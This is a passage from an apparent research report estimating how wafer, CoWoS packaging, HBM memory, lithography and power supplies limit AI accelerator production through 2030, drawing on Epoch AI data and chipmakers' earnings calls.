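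A blank wafer takes five to six months to become a finished accelerator. Server makers then spend some weeks building the chips into racks with networking and cooling, and the owner still has to install the racks. Few chips from wafers started after mid-2030 will run any AI that year.

### Who uses the scarce parts

Epoch AI's study of chip components compares the supply of wafers, CoWoS and HBM with the amounts that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used. It calculates wafer supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process generation by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 for 3 nm and $17,500 for 5 nm, and adding about a tenth for other manufacturers. It uses analysts' estimates of capacity for CoWoS and the size of the market in dollars for HBM.

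Epoch AI estimates what the four designers used by starting with the chips they sold, then adding unsold stock and chips that export rules kept them from selling, such as the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia wrote off in 2025. It works out how much of each part these chips contain and counts each part in the quarter when the designer used it, rather than when the chip was sold. Because many inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values.

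The four designers took over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers (those for processors at 3 nm to 5 nm). Epoch AI's more detailed methodology gives slightly different shares of 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. Total wafer supply is 3.2–3.5 million in the first version and about 3.8 million in the second, so the four designers' share works out to around 400,000 wafers in both.

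Outside estimates of CoWoS wafer use mostly agree. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers in 2024, and the bank JP Morgan estimated 192,000. Their figures for Google's chips in 2025 differ more, with Epoch AI at 81,000 and JP Morgan at 96,000, possibly because the bank included other products that Broadcom makes.

AI chip designers are almost the only buyers of CoWoS and HBM, so they would take most of the supply even if there were plenty. A 90% share therefore does not prove a shortage by itself. How the shares changed over time is better evidence.

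### How the shortage moved

The four designers used 98% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Their share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% by the end of 2025, as Nvidia's newer chips carried far more memory and US export controls shut out Chinese buyers. The quarterly figures are uncertain, since shifting the assumed timing by a few weeks can change them by several points, but the fall in packaging share and the rise in memory share are too large for timing to explain.

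Wafer supply was a less strict limit in those years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, without waiting for new fabs.

In 2026 all three parts have been short. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January that cloud companies had told him TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that other shortages could wait. By July, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported simultaneous shortages of 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS.

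The market researcher TrendForce is more optimistic about packaging. It expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. TechSoda concludes that the tightest limit had already moved to HBM. In October, TSMC forecast that wafer supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, as 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported.

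HBM and 3 nm wafers are therefore probably in the shortest supply in late 2026, while packaging is still short but catching up. TSMC benefits when customers believe capacity is scarce, so its statements deserve some skepticism, but it is also spending over $60 billion this year as if they are true.

### Packaging capacity to 2028

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below come from analysts and supply-chain reports. Those for 2023 to 2025 are the ones Epoch AI uses, and the 2026 figure is TrendForce's. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) gives the 2027 range, which runs from TSMC's reported minimum target to the market's more optimistic estimates. The 2028 figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

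| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2027 (planned) | 200,000–260,000 | 1.8 times |
| 2028 (planned) | 260,000 | 1.1 times |

The apparent stall in 2028 may only appear because the figures come from different sources. Capacity plans have also tended to rise. TSMC first aimed for 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and is now on course for about 130,000.

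Packaging can grow this fast because it is cheaper and quicker to add than fabs. TSMC is spending 70% to 80% of its 2026 capital budget on advanced wafer production and 10% to 20% on packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined. Packaging equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

The number of finished packages can grow more slowly than the number of wafers because packages are getting larger. TSMC now mass-produces packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area. Larger packages hold more dies and memory, but fewer of them fit on a wafer. Accelerators also face new competition for packaging capacity. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*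 (Yang, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that AMD will take a larger share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2027 because AI agents need more general-purpose processors.

Customers who can't get CoWoS can now turn to other packaging suppliers. Intel's EMIB method joins dies with small silicon bridges set into the base of the package, which avoids the large interposer. Wei welcomed it because every chip that Intel packages frees TSMC to sell more wafers. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that specialist packaging firms are expanding too. The largest are ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests that scarcity is also raising the price of CoWoS, which makes the alternatives more attractive. It is unclear how much capacity they will add by 2030.

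### Why wafers could become the limit

AI chip designers could expand quickly in 2024 and 2025 partly because they used so few of the world's advanced wafers. But if their use doubled every year from 400,000 wafers in 2025, it would reach 3.2 million in 2028, close to the world's output of advanced wafers in 2025. TSMC's total capacity has grown by only about 4% to 9% a year.

AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC expected accelerator revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year until 2029, and total revenue by about 25% a year. If both rates hold, accelerators will make up about 45% of its revenue in 2029. In July, chief executive C.C. Wei declined to update the AI forecast but said growth would be stronger.

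Accelerators are also moving onto the production lines that make phone chips. Most of Nvidia's chips so far have used the 5 nm family, but its next generation, Rubin, uses 3 nm. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers together. The balance is already shifting toward high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, PC processors and networking. It brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 21% for smartphones, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

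AI chip designers are well placed to outbid other buyers for wafers. Logic wafers made up $7.0 billion of the $52.1 billion they spent on chip components in 2025, so doubling the price of wafers would raise their component bill by about 13%. Phone makers have much thinner margins to absorb the same increase. However, TSMC prefers to set prices with long-term customers in mind and says it does not favour particular customers when capacity is short, so capacity may shift toward AI more slowly than it would in an auction.

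New fabs take even longer. Wei says it takes two to three years to build one and another one to two years to bring it to full output. He expected TSMC's 2026 spending to add almost nothing that year, a little in 2027 and much more in 2028 and 2029. A fab that TSMC approves after 2027 will therefore contribute little by 2030.

The schedule for the next few years is largely fixed. 张, in *台积电法说会*, gives TSMC's plans as of October 2026:

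- New 3 nm fabs in Tainan, Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028.
- The second Arizona fab should start making 3 nm wafers in the third quarter of 2027, and a fab in Japan should follow in 2028.
- Annual 2 nm capacity should more than double in 2027.

TSMC also converts 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers. This eases the worst shortage but reduces 5 nm capacity, so it adds less to total capacity than the new fabs do.

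Caution may limit TSMC's expansion as much as construction time does. TSMC bears the cost if demand falls short, and Wei says that customers' forecasts add up to more than he believes. His staff now visit data centre sites to check that the buildings and power exist before TSMC commits to making the chips.

### The supply of lithography machines

Advanced wafers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines (eWeek, *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*, 2026). It sold roughly 50 a year between 2023 and 2025. Memory makers buy some of them, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's machines.

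As a rough estimate, an EUV machine that exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs three-quarters of the time makes about 81,000 exposures a month. If a 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures, one machine supports about 4,000 wafers a month. If 30 of each year's 50 machines go to logic fabs, they add capacity for about 1.4 million wafers a year. The addition could be half that if newer generations need more exposures or memory makers take more machines.

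Five years of such additions would raise output from about 3.5 million advanced wafers in 2025 to between 7 million and 10.5 million in 2030. According to Epoch AI's figures, output rose by about 1.3 million wafers between 2024 and 2025, close to the faster rate, although some of that growth probably came from filling idle lines. ASML could raise the total by building more machines and, according to an analyst on TSMC's July call, had just announced an expansion for 2028. TSMC said in July that it saw no bottleneck in its expansion plans, but in October it said equipment supply was tight.

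### From wafers to accelerators

The number of accelerators in a wafer depends on the size of the dies and how many of them work. For Nvidia's B200, which has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, the steps are:

1. A 300 mm wafer, less a 3 mm unusable rim, has an area of about 67,900 square millimetres. That would fit 85 such dies, but rectangles waste space along a curved edge, which leaves about 62.
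2. Epoch AI puts the share of working dies at 50% to 85% for advanced processors. At 70%, 43 dies work.
3. At two dies per chip, 43 dies make about 21.7 chips. Losing 2% in packaging leaves about 21.
4. Each chip counts as 2.5 H100e, so the wafer yields about 53 H100e.

At $17,500 a wafer, the working silicon in each chip costs about $800, while Nvidia's previous generation sold for $25,000 or more.

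Actual output per wafer has been lower. In 2025, designers used about 400,000 wafers and sold 10 million to 13 million H100e, or 25 to 33 H100e per wafer. Some wafers went into unsold stock and some into weaker chips such as the H20. An estimate based on the best chip on the market is therefore about twice what an average wafer delivers.

Output per wafer is about to rise sharply. Nvidia's published rating for Rubin works out at about eight H100e per chip. Rubin also has two large dies, which implies around 170 H100e per wafer at the same yields. The table below assumes 100 to 200 H100e per wafer for the average accelerator in 2030. The low figure allows for the usual gap between the best chip and the average, and the high one assumes designs keep improving at 2 nm.

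| Wafer-based ceiling for 2030 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers made in the world | 7 million | 8.5 million | 10.5 million |
| Share used for AI accelerators | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Wafers for AI accelerators | 2.1 million | 3.8 million | 6.3 million |
| H100e per wafer | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Accelerators made in the year | 210 million H100e | 570 million H100e | 1,260 million H100e |
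| Implied growth in yearly sales since 2025 | 1.7 times a year | 2.1 times a year | 2.5 times a year |

Wafer supply would allow sales to keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030 only if every assumption in the table turned out favourably. Growth is more likely to slow to around twofold a year, and the slowdown would probably become visible around 2028, when AI chip designers can no longer get many more wafers from other customers. The assumption about AI's share of wafers is the weakest, because it depends on how many wafers phone and PC makers give up.

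Packaging would need to expand along with fabrication, because in 2025 the four designers used nearly one and a half CoWoS wafers for every logic wafer. At that ratio, the low case requires about 250,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2030, which TSMC already plans to exceed by 2028. The middle case requires about 460,000 and the high case about 760,000. TSMC and its rivals could plausibly reach the middle figure, which would take a 1.8-fold increase over two years. TSMC recently achieved a larger increase in one year. The ceiling also assumes that HBM supply keeps pace. If it did not, H100e counts would overstate the chips' performance.

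### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced wafers, mostly in Taiwan. It is building 13 more wafer and packaging plants there and five or six abroad. It also starts each new generation in Taiwan so that engineers can work next to its research teams. The best accelerators of 2030 will therefore probably be made there too.

Arizona is the main alternative. TSMC's first fab there has been producing in volume since late 2024, and the company has raised its planned investment in the state to $265 billion. It expects to have about 30% of its 2 nm and more advanced capacity in Arizona when the site is complete, but has not said when that will be. Packaging there lags behind wafer production. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits to build its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona, so wafers made there may still have to be shipped across the Pacific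 for packaging. TSMC is also assessing sites in Texas and discussing whether it could run Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies plan to build.

Taiwan's electricity depends on imported gas, which a blockade or a distant war could interrupt. During a conflict in the Middle East in spring 2026, TSMC told investors on its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the government had secured enough gas through at least May.

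If Taiwanese production stopped, existing data centres would keep running, but the fleet would almost stop growing. At the recent growth rate, the world's total would rise from about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 to about 130 million a year later. Without Taiwan, it would stay much closer to 50 million. Customers could not switch quickly to Samsung or Intel. Wei estimates that adapting a design to another manufacturer and bringing it to volume takes about five years. He has an interest in giving a high figure, but even if the switch took half as long, several years of growth would be lost.

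### China's separate supply chain

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Chinese fabs therefore print fine patterns with older machines in several passes, which adds steps and defects, so each wafer yields fewer good chips. Epoch AI's component study does not cover Huawei or Cambricon, so their output would add to the ceiling above.

Memory limits Chinese production as well. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before US export controls took effect. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so those could supply about 1.75 million such chips. Once those run out, Chinese designers would need domestic or smuggled HBM.

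If Chinese makers had 3% of world sales in 2030, as Huawei did in 2024, they would add fewer than 20 million H100e to the middle case. Even that would require them to double their output every year without EUV machines. Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 because China has too few good chips, though it has abundant electricity.

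## How far does the supply of high-bandwidth memory limit the fleet?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the tightest limit on the fleet today. On rough assumptions, it would hold accelerator output in 2030 to about half of what the wafer supply would allow. Chip factories could probably make enough processors for 210 million to 1,260 million H100e that year, but a processor can't serve a large model without fast memory beside it. HBM makers have already sold most of their 2027 output and expect shortages until at least 2028.

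### How companies make HBM

HBM is a form of DRAM, the memory in which computers keep the data they are working on. A DRAM maker prints billions of cells, each storing one bit as an electric charge, onto a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. For a PC, it packages the dies and mounts them on a small circuit board that exchanges data with the processor over 64 lines.

To make HBM, the company also etches thousands of vertical holes through each die and fills them with copper. It thins the dies, stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die that passes data to and from the processor, and connects the layers through the copper. A stack has 1,024 data lines in HBM3E and 2,048 in HBM4, which is replacing it. SemiAnalysis places HBM between SRAM, the memory inside processors, which is very fast but holds little data for its size, and ordinary DRAM, which is cheap and dense but slow.

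A wafer of HBM yields about a third as many gigabytes as a wafer of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary memory, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). HBM's copper columns and the circuits around them take up space that could hold memory cells. Stacking also wastes good silicon, because one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 98% chance of working, 85% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 78% of twelve-layer stacks do.

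The ratio is getting worse. By June 2026 Micron put it at more than three to one (S&P Global, 2026). Samsung expects it to keep rising because the next generations, HBM4E and HBM5, have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*).

HBM therefore takes up a much larger share of factory capacity than of output. In October 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*, HBM made up about 20% of SK Hynix's DRAM shipments but probably more than half of its operating profit. If the 20% is a share of gigabytes, and a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as many wafers as a gigabyte of other DRAM, HBM used about 43% of the company's DRAM wafers (0.2 × 3 = 0.6, against 0.8 for everything else).

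SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control about 95% of DRAM production, according to Fortune (2026), and a company has to make good DRAM before it can make good HBM. A newcomer would also have to learn to stack dies without ruining many of them, and then pass the chip designers' tests. Those tests can delay even the established makers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists shifting approval dates for HBM3E among the reasons the HBM market grew unevenly in 2024 and 2025.

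### How much HBM has shipped, and what it costs

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped from 2022 to the end of 2025 can together read about 70 million TB/s from their memory, and that this total has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Their total arithmetic speed grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year, though both rates include the early period when the stock was very small.

Epoch AI multiplied each chip model's quarterly shipments by its bandwidth. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI estimated how quickly the faster H200 replaced the H100. It assumed an S-shaped curve and fitted it to six pieces of public evidence, such as reports that the H200 made up only about 5% of these sales in the second quarter of 2024 and about 55% by the end of the year.

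Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 68 million to 75 million TB/s for the total and 4.0 to 4.5 for the growth rate. These ranges account only for uncertainty about which versions of certain chips sold best. The shipment counts are even less certain, so the real error is larger. The estimate also includes chips that owners have not yet installed.

Memory is now by far the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The 63% could be 60% to 67% if only the memory cost is wrong, or 54% to 73% if the costs of all components are wrong in the directions that shift memory's share the most. Component spending by the four big designers rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

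The supply of HBM limits chip designers much more than its price does. HBM makes up 63% of the component bill, so doubling its price would raise the bill by 63%, compared with about 13% for doubling the price of wafers. Designers could still afford the higher HBM price. Nvidia alone took in $111 billion from AI computing products in the nine months to October 2025.

### What the makers plan to 2030

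| Maker | New capacity | Output already committed |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X plant at full output by the end of 2026; first Yongin fab from 2027 | Over half of 2027 and 2028 capacity under contract; "effectively sold out" through 2029 |
| Samsung | HBM4E in volume from the first half of 2027; more investment in memory plants in 2027 | All 2027 HBM; aims to have 60–70% of its 2030 capacity under long-term contracts |
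| Micron | HBM packaging plant in Singapore contributing from 2027; Idaho fabs in mid-2027 and by the end of 2028; New York fab from 2030 | Over 75% of 2027 output, including most of its HBM |

SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that customers wanted more than twice as much memory as it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年*). It expects the shortage to last until 2030. A year earlier, it was sold out only through 2026 (The Korea Times, 2025, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*).

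The newer statement is weaker than it sounds, because "sold out" includes orders that SK Hynix is still negotiating. Firm contracts cover a little over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Customers who fear a shortage may also ask for more than they need.

The contracts are better evidence of demand. Under Micron's 26 long-term agreements, customers must pay whether or not they take the memory, according to *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* (鲍, 2026). The agreements cover about $150 billion in future sales, and customers have backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. Some run to 2031.

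New factories will add little memory supply before 2028. On Samsung's July 2026 earnings call, its memory chief, Jaejune Kim, said that a new fab takes more than three years to start production. The company doubts that the industry's higher spending in 2027 will add much output in 2028. Micron has raised its planned US investment to more than $250 billion, but that covers spending through 2035 (Chen, 2026, *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*). It has just broken ground on its New York fab, which will add little output by 2030.

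The makers may also hold back because DRAM has a long history of booms followed by gluts. SK Hynix is putting up its new buildings early but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand appears, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Investors have doubts too. The Irish Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening* (2026) notes that Samsung's shares fell in October when the company reported record profits.

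Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix are all moving to HBM4. Micron began shipping it for Nvidia's Vera Rubin in March 2026. HBM4 made up 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. SK Hynix expected it to overtake HBM3E in the fourth quarter, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Micron plans to introduce HBM4E in 2027 and HBM6 in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026).

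### Ordinary memory has become expensive

Every wafer a DRAM maker uses for HBM is one it can't use for phones, PCs and servers. Micron expected the industry to ship only about 20% more gigabytes of DRAM in 2026, and SK Hynix expects growth in the mid-20% range in 2027, while demand has grown much faster.

Samsung's average DRAM price rose 20% in the third quarter of 2026, and the price of NAND, the flash memory used for storage, rose nearly 10%, according to 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应仍将紧张* (2026). SK Hynix's DRAM prices rose by a high-twenties percentage in the same quarter and by about as much in the quarter before, for a total of roughly 60% in six months.

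Micron's gross margin rose from 57% in the quarter ending November 2025 to 87% three quarters later, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), so its cost per dollar of sales fell from 43 cents to 13. If its cost per gigabyte stayed the same, its average price more than tripled.

SK Hynix expects sales of PCs and phones to fall because of high prices and short supply. That would free some DRAM for AI, but memory makers might not turn it into HBM. Micron says large price rises for its 2027 HBM have narrowed the gap in margins between HBM and ordinary DRAM, which implies that HBM had become the less profitable of the two. AI chip designers now have to outbid the buyers of ordinary memory, including cloud companies that need it for the servers where agents run their tools.

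### How many copies of a model would fit

The main chips have similar ratios of memory to bandwidth, so memory size can be roughly estimated from bandwidth. The H100 has about 24 GB of memory for each TB/s of bandwidth, the H200 29, the B200 22.5 and AMD's MI355X 36. At those ratios, 70 million TB/s corresponds to between 1.6 and 2.5 exabytes of memory (an exabyte, or EB, is a billion gigabytes).

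Adding up the memory in the best-known chips narrows the range. Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI infers that about 1.3 million of these were H200s, which leaves 2.7 million H100s. It reached the H200 figure by taking the roughly 2 million that a Bloomberg report implied Nvidia had made and subtracting the 700,000 or so that Reuters reported were still unsold at the start of 2026. Nvidia lists 288 GB of memory for the GB300. For the GB200, the table uses the B200's 180 GB.

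| Chips shipped by the end of 2025 | Number | Total bandwidth | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 1.5 million | 12.0 million TB/s | 0.43 EB |
| GB200 | 1.9 million | 15.2 million TB/s | 0.34 EB |
| H200 | 1.3 million | 6.2 million TB/s | 0.18 EB |
| H100 | 2.7 million | 9.0 million TB/s | 0.22 EB |
| All others, at 22.5–36 GB per TB/s | | 27.5 million TB/s | 0.62–0.99 EB |
| Total | | 70 million TB/s | 1.8–2.2 EB |

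Two exabytes is a fair central figure, enough for 4 million copies of a one-trillion-parameter model at 500 GB each. Only 60% to 80% of the chips sold by then were running, which lowers the number of copies to between 2.4 million and 3.2 million.

Each copy also needs room for the KV caches of the sessions it serves, so the memory can't all go to weights. The next table shows how many copies fit in 2 EB, depending on how many long sessions each copy serves (128,000 tokens, or about 4.5 GB, per session).

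| Long sessions per copy | Memory for one copy and its caches | Copies that fit in 2 EB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 GB | 4.0 million |
| 10 | 545 GB | 3.7 million |
| 100 | 950 GB | 2.1 million |
| 200 | 1,400 GB | 1.4 million |

If each copy served 100 long sessions at once, the memory would hold about half the maximum number of copies and about 210 million sessions in total. The fleet could not serve all of these sessions, because some chips are not running and others lack the arithmetic speed or the links to serve so many.

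Memory matters more than these averages suggest because the weights occupy 500 GB before a server can hold any sessions. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, which leaves room for about 30 long sessions. One with eight GB300s has 2,304 GB, or 3.6 times as much, but has room for about 400 sessions, or 13 times as many. An operator could link several H100 servers so that they share one copy of the weights, but the slow links between servers would reduce the speed.

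Memory bandwidth limits how fast each session runs. A chip with 30 GB of memory for each TB/s of bandwidth takes 30 milliseconds to read all of its memory once. If the weights and caches fill the chip and it reads all of them for each new token, no session can run faster than about 33 tokens per second.

### How many accelerators HBM would allow in 2030

HBM output in 2030 depends on how fast DRAM factories expand, how many of their wafers go to HBM, and how many wafers each gigabyte takes. The makers don't publish these figures for the whole industry, so the estimate below rests partly on assumptions. It starts from 2025 shipments, which were about 1.5 EB, or three-quarters of the 2 EB, if the 4.1-fold growth rate held that year.

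| HBM-based ceiling for 2030 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in DRAM capacity, measured in DDR5 | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Share of DRAM wafers used for HBM (assumed 20% in 2025) | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Wafers per gigabyte compared with DDR5 (3 in 2025) | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| HBM output compared with 2025 | 3.7 times | 6.5 times | 11 times |
| HBM in chips sold during the year | 5.6 EB | 9.8 EB | 16.7 EB |
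| Accelerators at 36 GB per H100e | 160 million H100e | 270 million H100e | 460 million H100e |
| Implied growth in yearly sales since 2025 | 1.6 times a year | 1.8 times a year | 2.0 times a year |

In the middle case, DRAM capacity grows 25% a year for five years, to 3.05 times its 2025 level. Raising HBM's share of wafers from 20% to 50% multiplies HBM output by another 2.5, but the worse wafer ratio cuts the total by a seventh. HBM output in 2030 is therefore 6.5 times that of 2025, which is growth of about 45% a year. In December 2025, before most of the 2026 price rises, Micron forecast similar growth in the HBM market of about 40% a year in dollars, from $35 billion to $100 billion in 2028.

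The starting share of 20% is the weakest assumption. SK Hynix's share was probably about twice that, while Samsung and Micron sold less HBM. If the industry's share was already 30% in 2025, it has less room to grow, and the middle case falls to about 180 million H100e.

The figure of 36 GB per H100e comes from Rubin, which has 288 GB of memory and counts as about eight H100e. In 2025 the average was about 115 GB per H100e. The ceiling therefore assumes that designers cut memory per unit of arithmetic by two-thirds. If they kept it at 115 GB, the middle case would be only about 85 million H100e.

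Designers could also cut the memory per H100e further. The middle case for fabrication allows 570 million H100e, but using every wafer would leave only 17 GB for each. Such chips would add a lot of arithmetic capacity, which helps with training and processing prompts, but much less capacity to run agents. Total H100e could then keep growing at the pace of wafer supply, while the capacity to run agents grew at the slower pace of HBM supply.

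HBM4 partly offsets this limit by doubling the number of data lines per stack. This lets bandwidth grow faster than memory capacity, so each session can run faster even if fewer fit in memory.

### Ways to use less HBM

SK Hynix confirmed in October that some customers plan to replace twelve-layer HBM stacks with eight-layer ones, and press reports name Nvidia as one of them. The company said these customers want more stacks from a limited supply so that they can build more accelerators. They would have little reason to do this if processors were scarcer than memory, so their plan is good evidence that HBM is currently the tighter limit. The loss of capacity per stack can be small, since twelve layers of 24-gigabit dies hold 36 GB and eight layers of 32-gigabit dies hold 32 GB.

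Developers can also shrink the model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. The 500 GB figure already assumes half a byte per parameter, which is half the size of the 8-bit format and a quarter of the 16-bit one, so most of the easy savings are gone. Going down to a quarter of a byte would free 250 GB. A server with eight B200s could then hold about 260 long sessions instead of 209, but the model would probably make more mistakes.

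Compressing the caches helps more when sessions are long. Halving them would double the number of sessions on the same server and reduce the data the chips read for each token. Kimi K2.6 already needs only about 35 kilobytes per token because it stores the keys and values in compressed form. But longer sessions can easily cancel the gain. At 35 kilobytes per token, a session of a million tokens needs 35 GB, so the server would hold only about 27 such sessions.

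Operators can also move caches out of HBM while agents wait for a tool to finish. Moving a 4.5 GB cache over a 10 GB per second link takes about half a second, which hardly matters if the tool runs for a minute. If half the agents are waiting at any time, this roughly doubles the number a server can handle. Offloading does not work for sessions that are generating text, because the chip has to reread the cache for every token. At 30 tokens per second, one long session reads 135 GB per second, far more than the link can carry.

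Cheaper memory is also scarce, and much of it comes from the companies that make HBM. It still saves factory space, since a gigabyte of DDR5 takes a third or less of the wafer area of a gigabyte of HBM, and flash is denser still. SK Hynix is developing products for storing caches in cheaper memory. It plans high-bandwidth flash for the longer term, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). Moving idle caches to cheaper memory is probably the most useful of these measures for agents before 2030, because operators can do it with chips they already own.

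New suppliers are unlikely to change the supply of HBM much by 2030. The most likely new supplier is CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, which has been developing HBM. Most of its output would go to Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which need it because of US export controls. A company that started building a DRAM fab today would not produce its first wafers until about 2030, even if it already knew how to make HBM. Some designers avoid HBM by building memory into the processor, but these chips hold so little data that a large model needs hundreds or thousands of them.

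## Can power and data centres be built in time for the chips?

Accelerators need a building, cooling and electricity before they can run. Builders can finish a large AI data centre in under two years, but getting a grid connection, a large transformer or a gas turbine can take two to seven years. Power shortages will therefore probably delay the use of some chips and affect where many of them are installed. Whether they also limit the total number of chips in use depends on companies' ability to generate their own electricity and use the grid flexibly.

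### From one chip to a whole building

A chip's rated power leaves out the rest of the server, the cooling and the losses from converting electricity to the right voltage. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates a whole facility's peak draw by multiplying its IT power, the power that the computing hardware needs, by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others.

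The table applies those multipliers to Epoch AI's server figures for two Nvidia chips. The first row gives Nvidia's own ratings.

| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Chip with its share of the server | 1,275 W | 1,833 W |
| With cooling and other overhead | 1,530–1,785 W | 2,200–2,570 W |
| H100e per chip | 1 | 2.5 |
| Facility power per H100e | 1,530–1,785 W | 880–1,030 W |

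A rack of 72 GB200s draws about 132 kilowatts (72 × 1,833 W), while a rack in an ordinary data centre draws roughly 10. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. Owners therefore can't simply put new racks into old buildings, which lack the wiring and liquid cooling they need.

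The power needed per H100e is falling by about a quarter to a third each year. The GB200 needs 733 W of IT power per H100e, against 1,275 W for the H100, which reached customers a little over two years earlier, so computing capacity per watt improved by nearly 30% a year. It has grown faster at the largest sites, by about 43% a year. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for electrical power at a single site doubles every ten months (2.3-fold growth a year), and the record for computing capacity doubles every seven (3.3-fold).

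Individual sites vary widely around that trend. IT power is about 860 W per H100e at Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia chips. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which uses Trainium chips, should still need about 1,130 W when Amazon completes it in 2028. Meta's Hyperion site, also planned for completion in 2028, should need about 440 W. Epoch AI calculates most sites' computing power from their electrical capacity and the chips it expects them to hold, so these figures are not independent measurements of efficiency.

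### What the IEA projects for 2030

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). They used about 485 TWh in 2025. The projection comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), which assumes that governments carry out the policies they have announced.

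A year has 8,760 hours, so dividing by that number turns annual electricity use into average power:

| | 2025 | 2030 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
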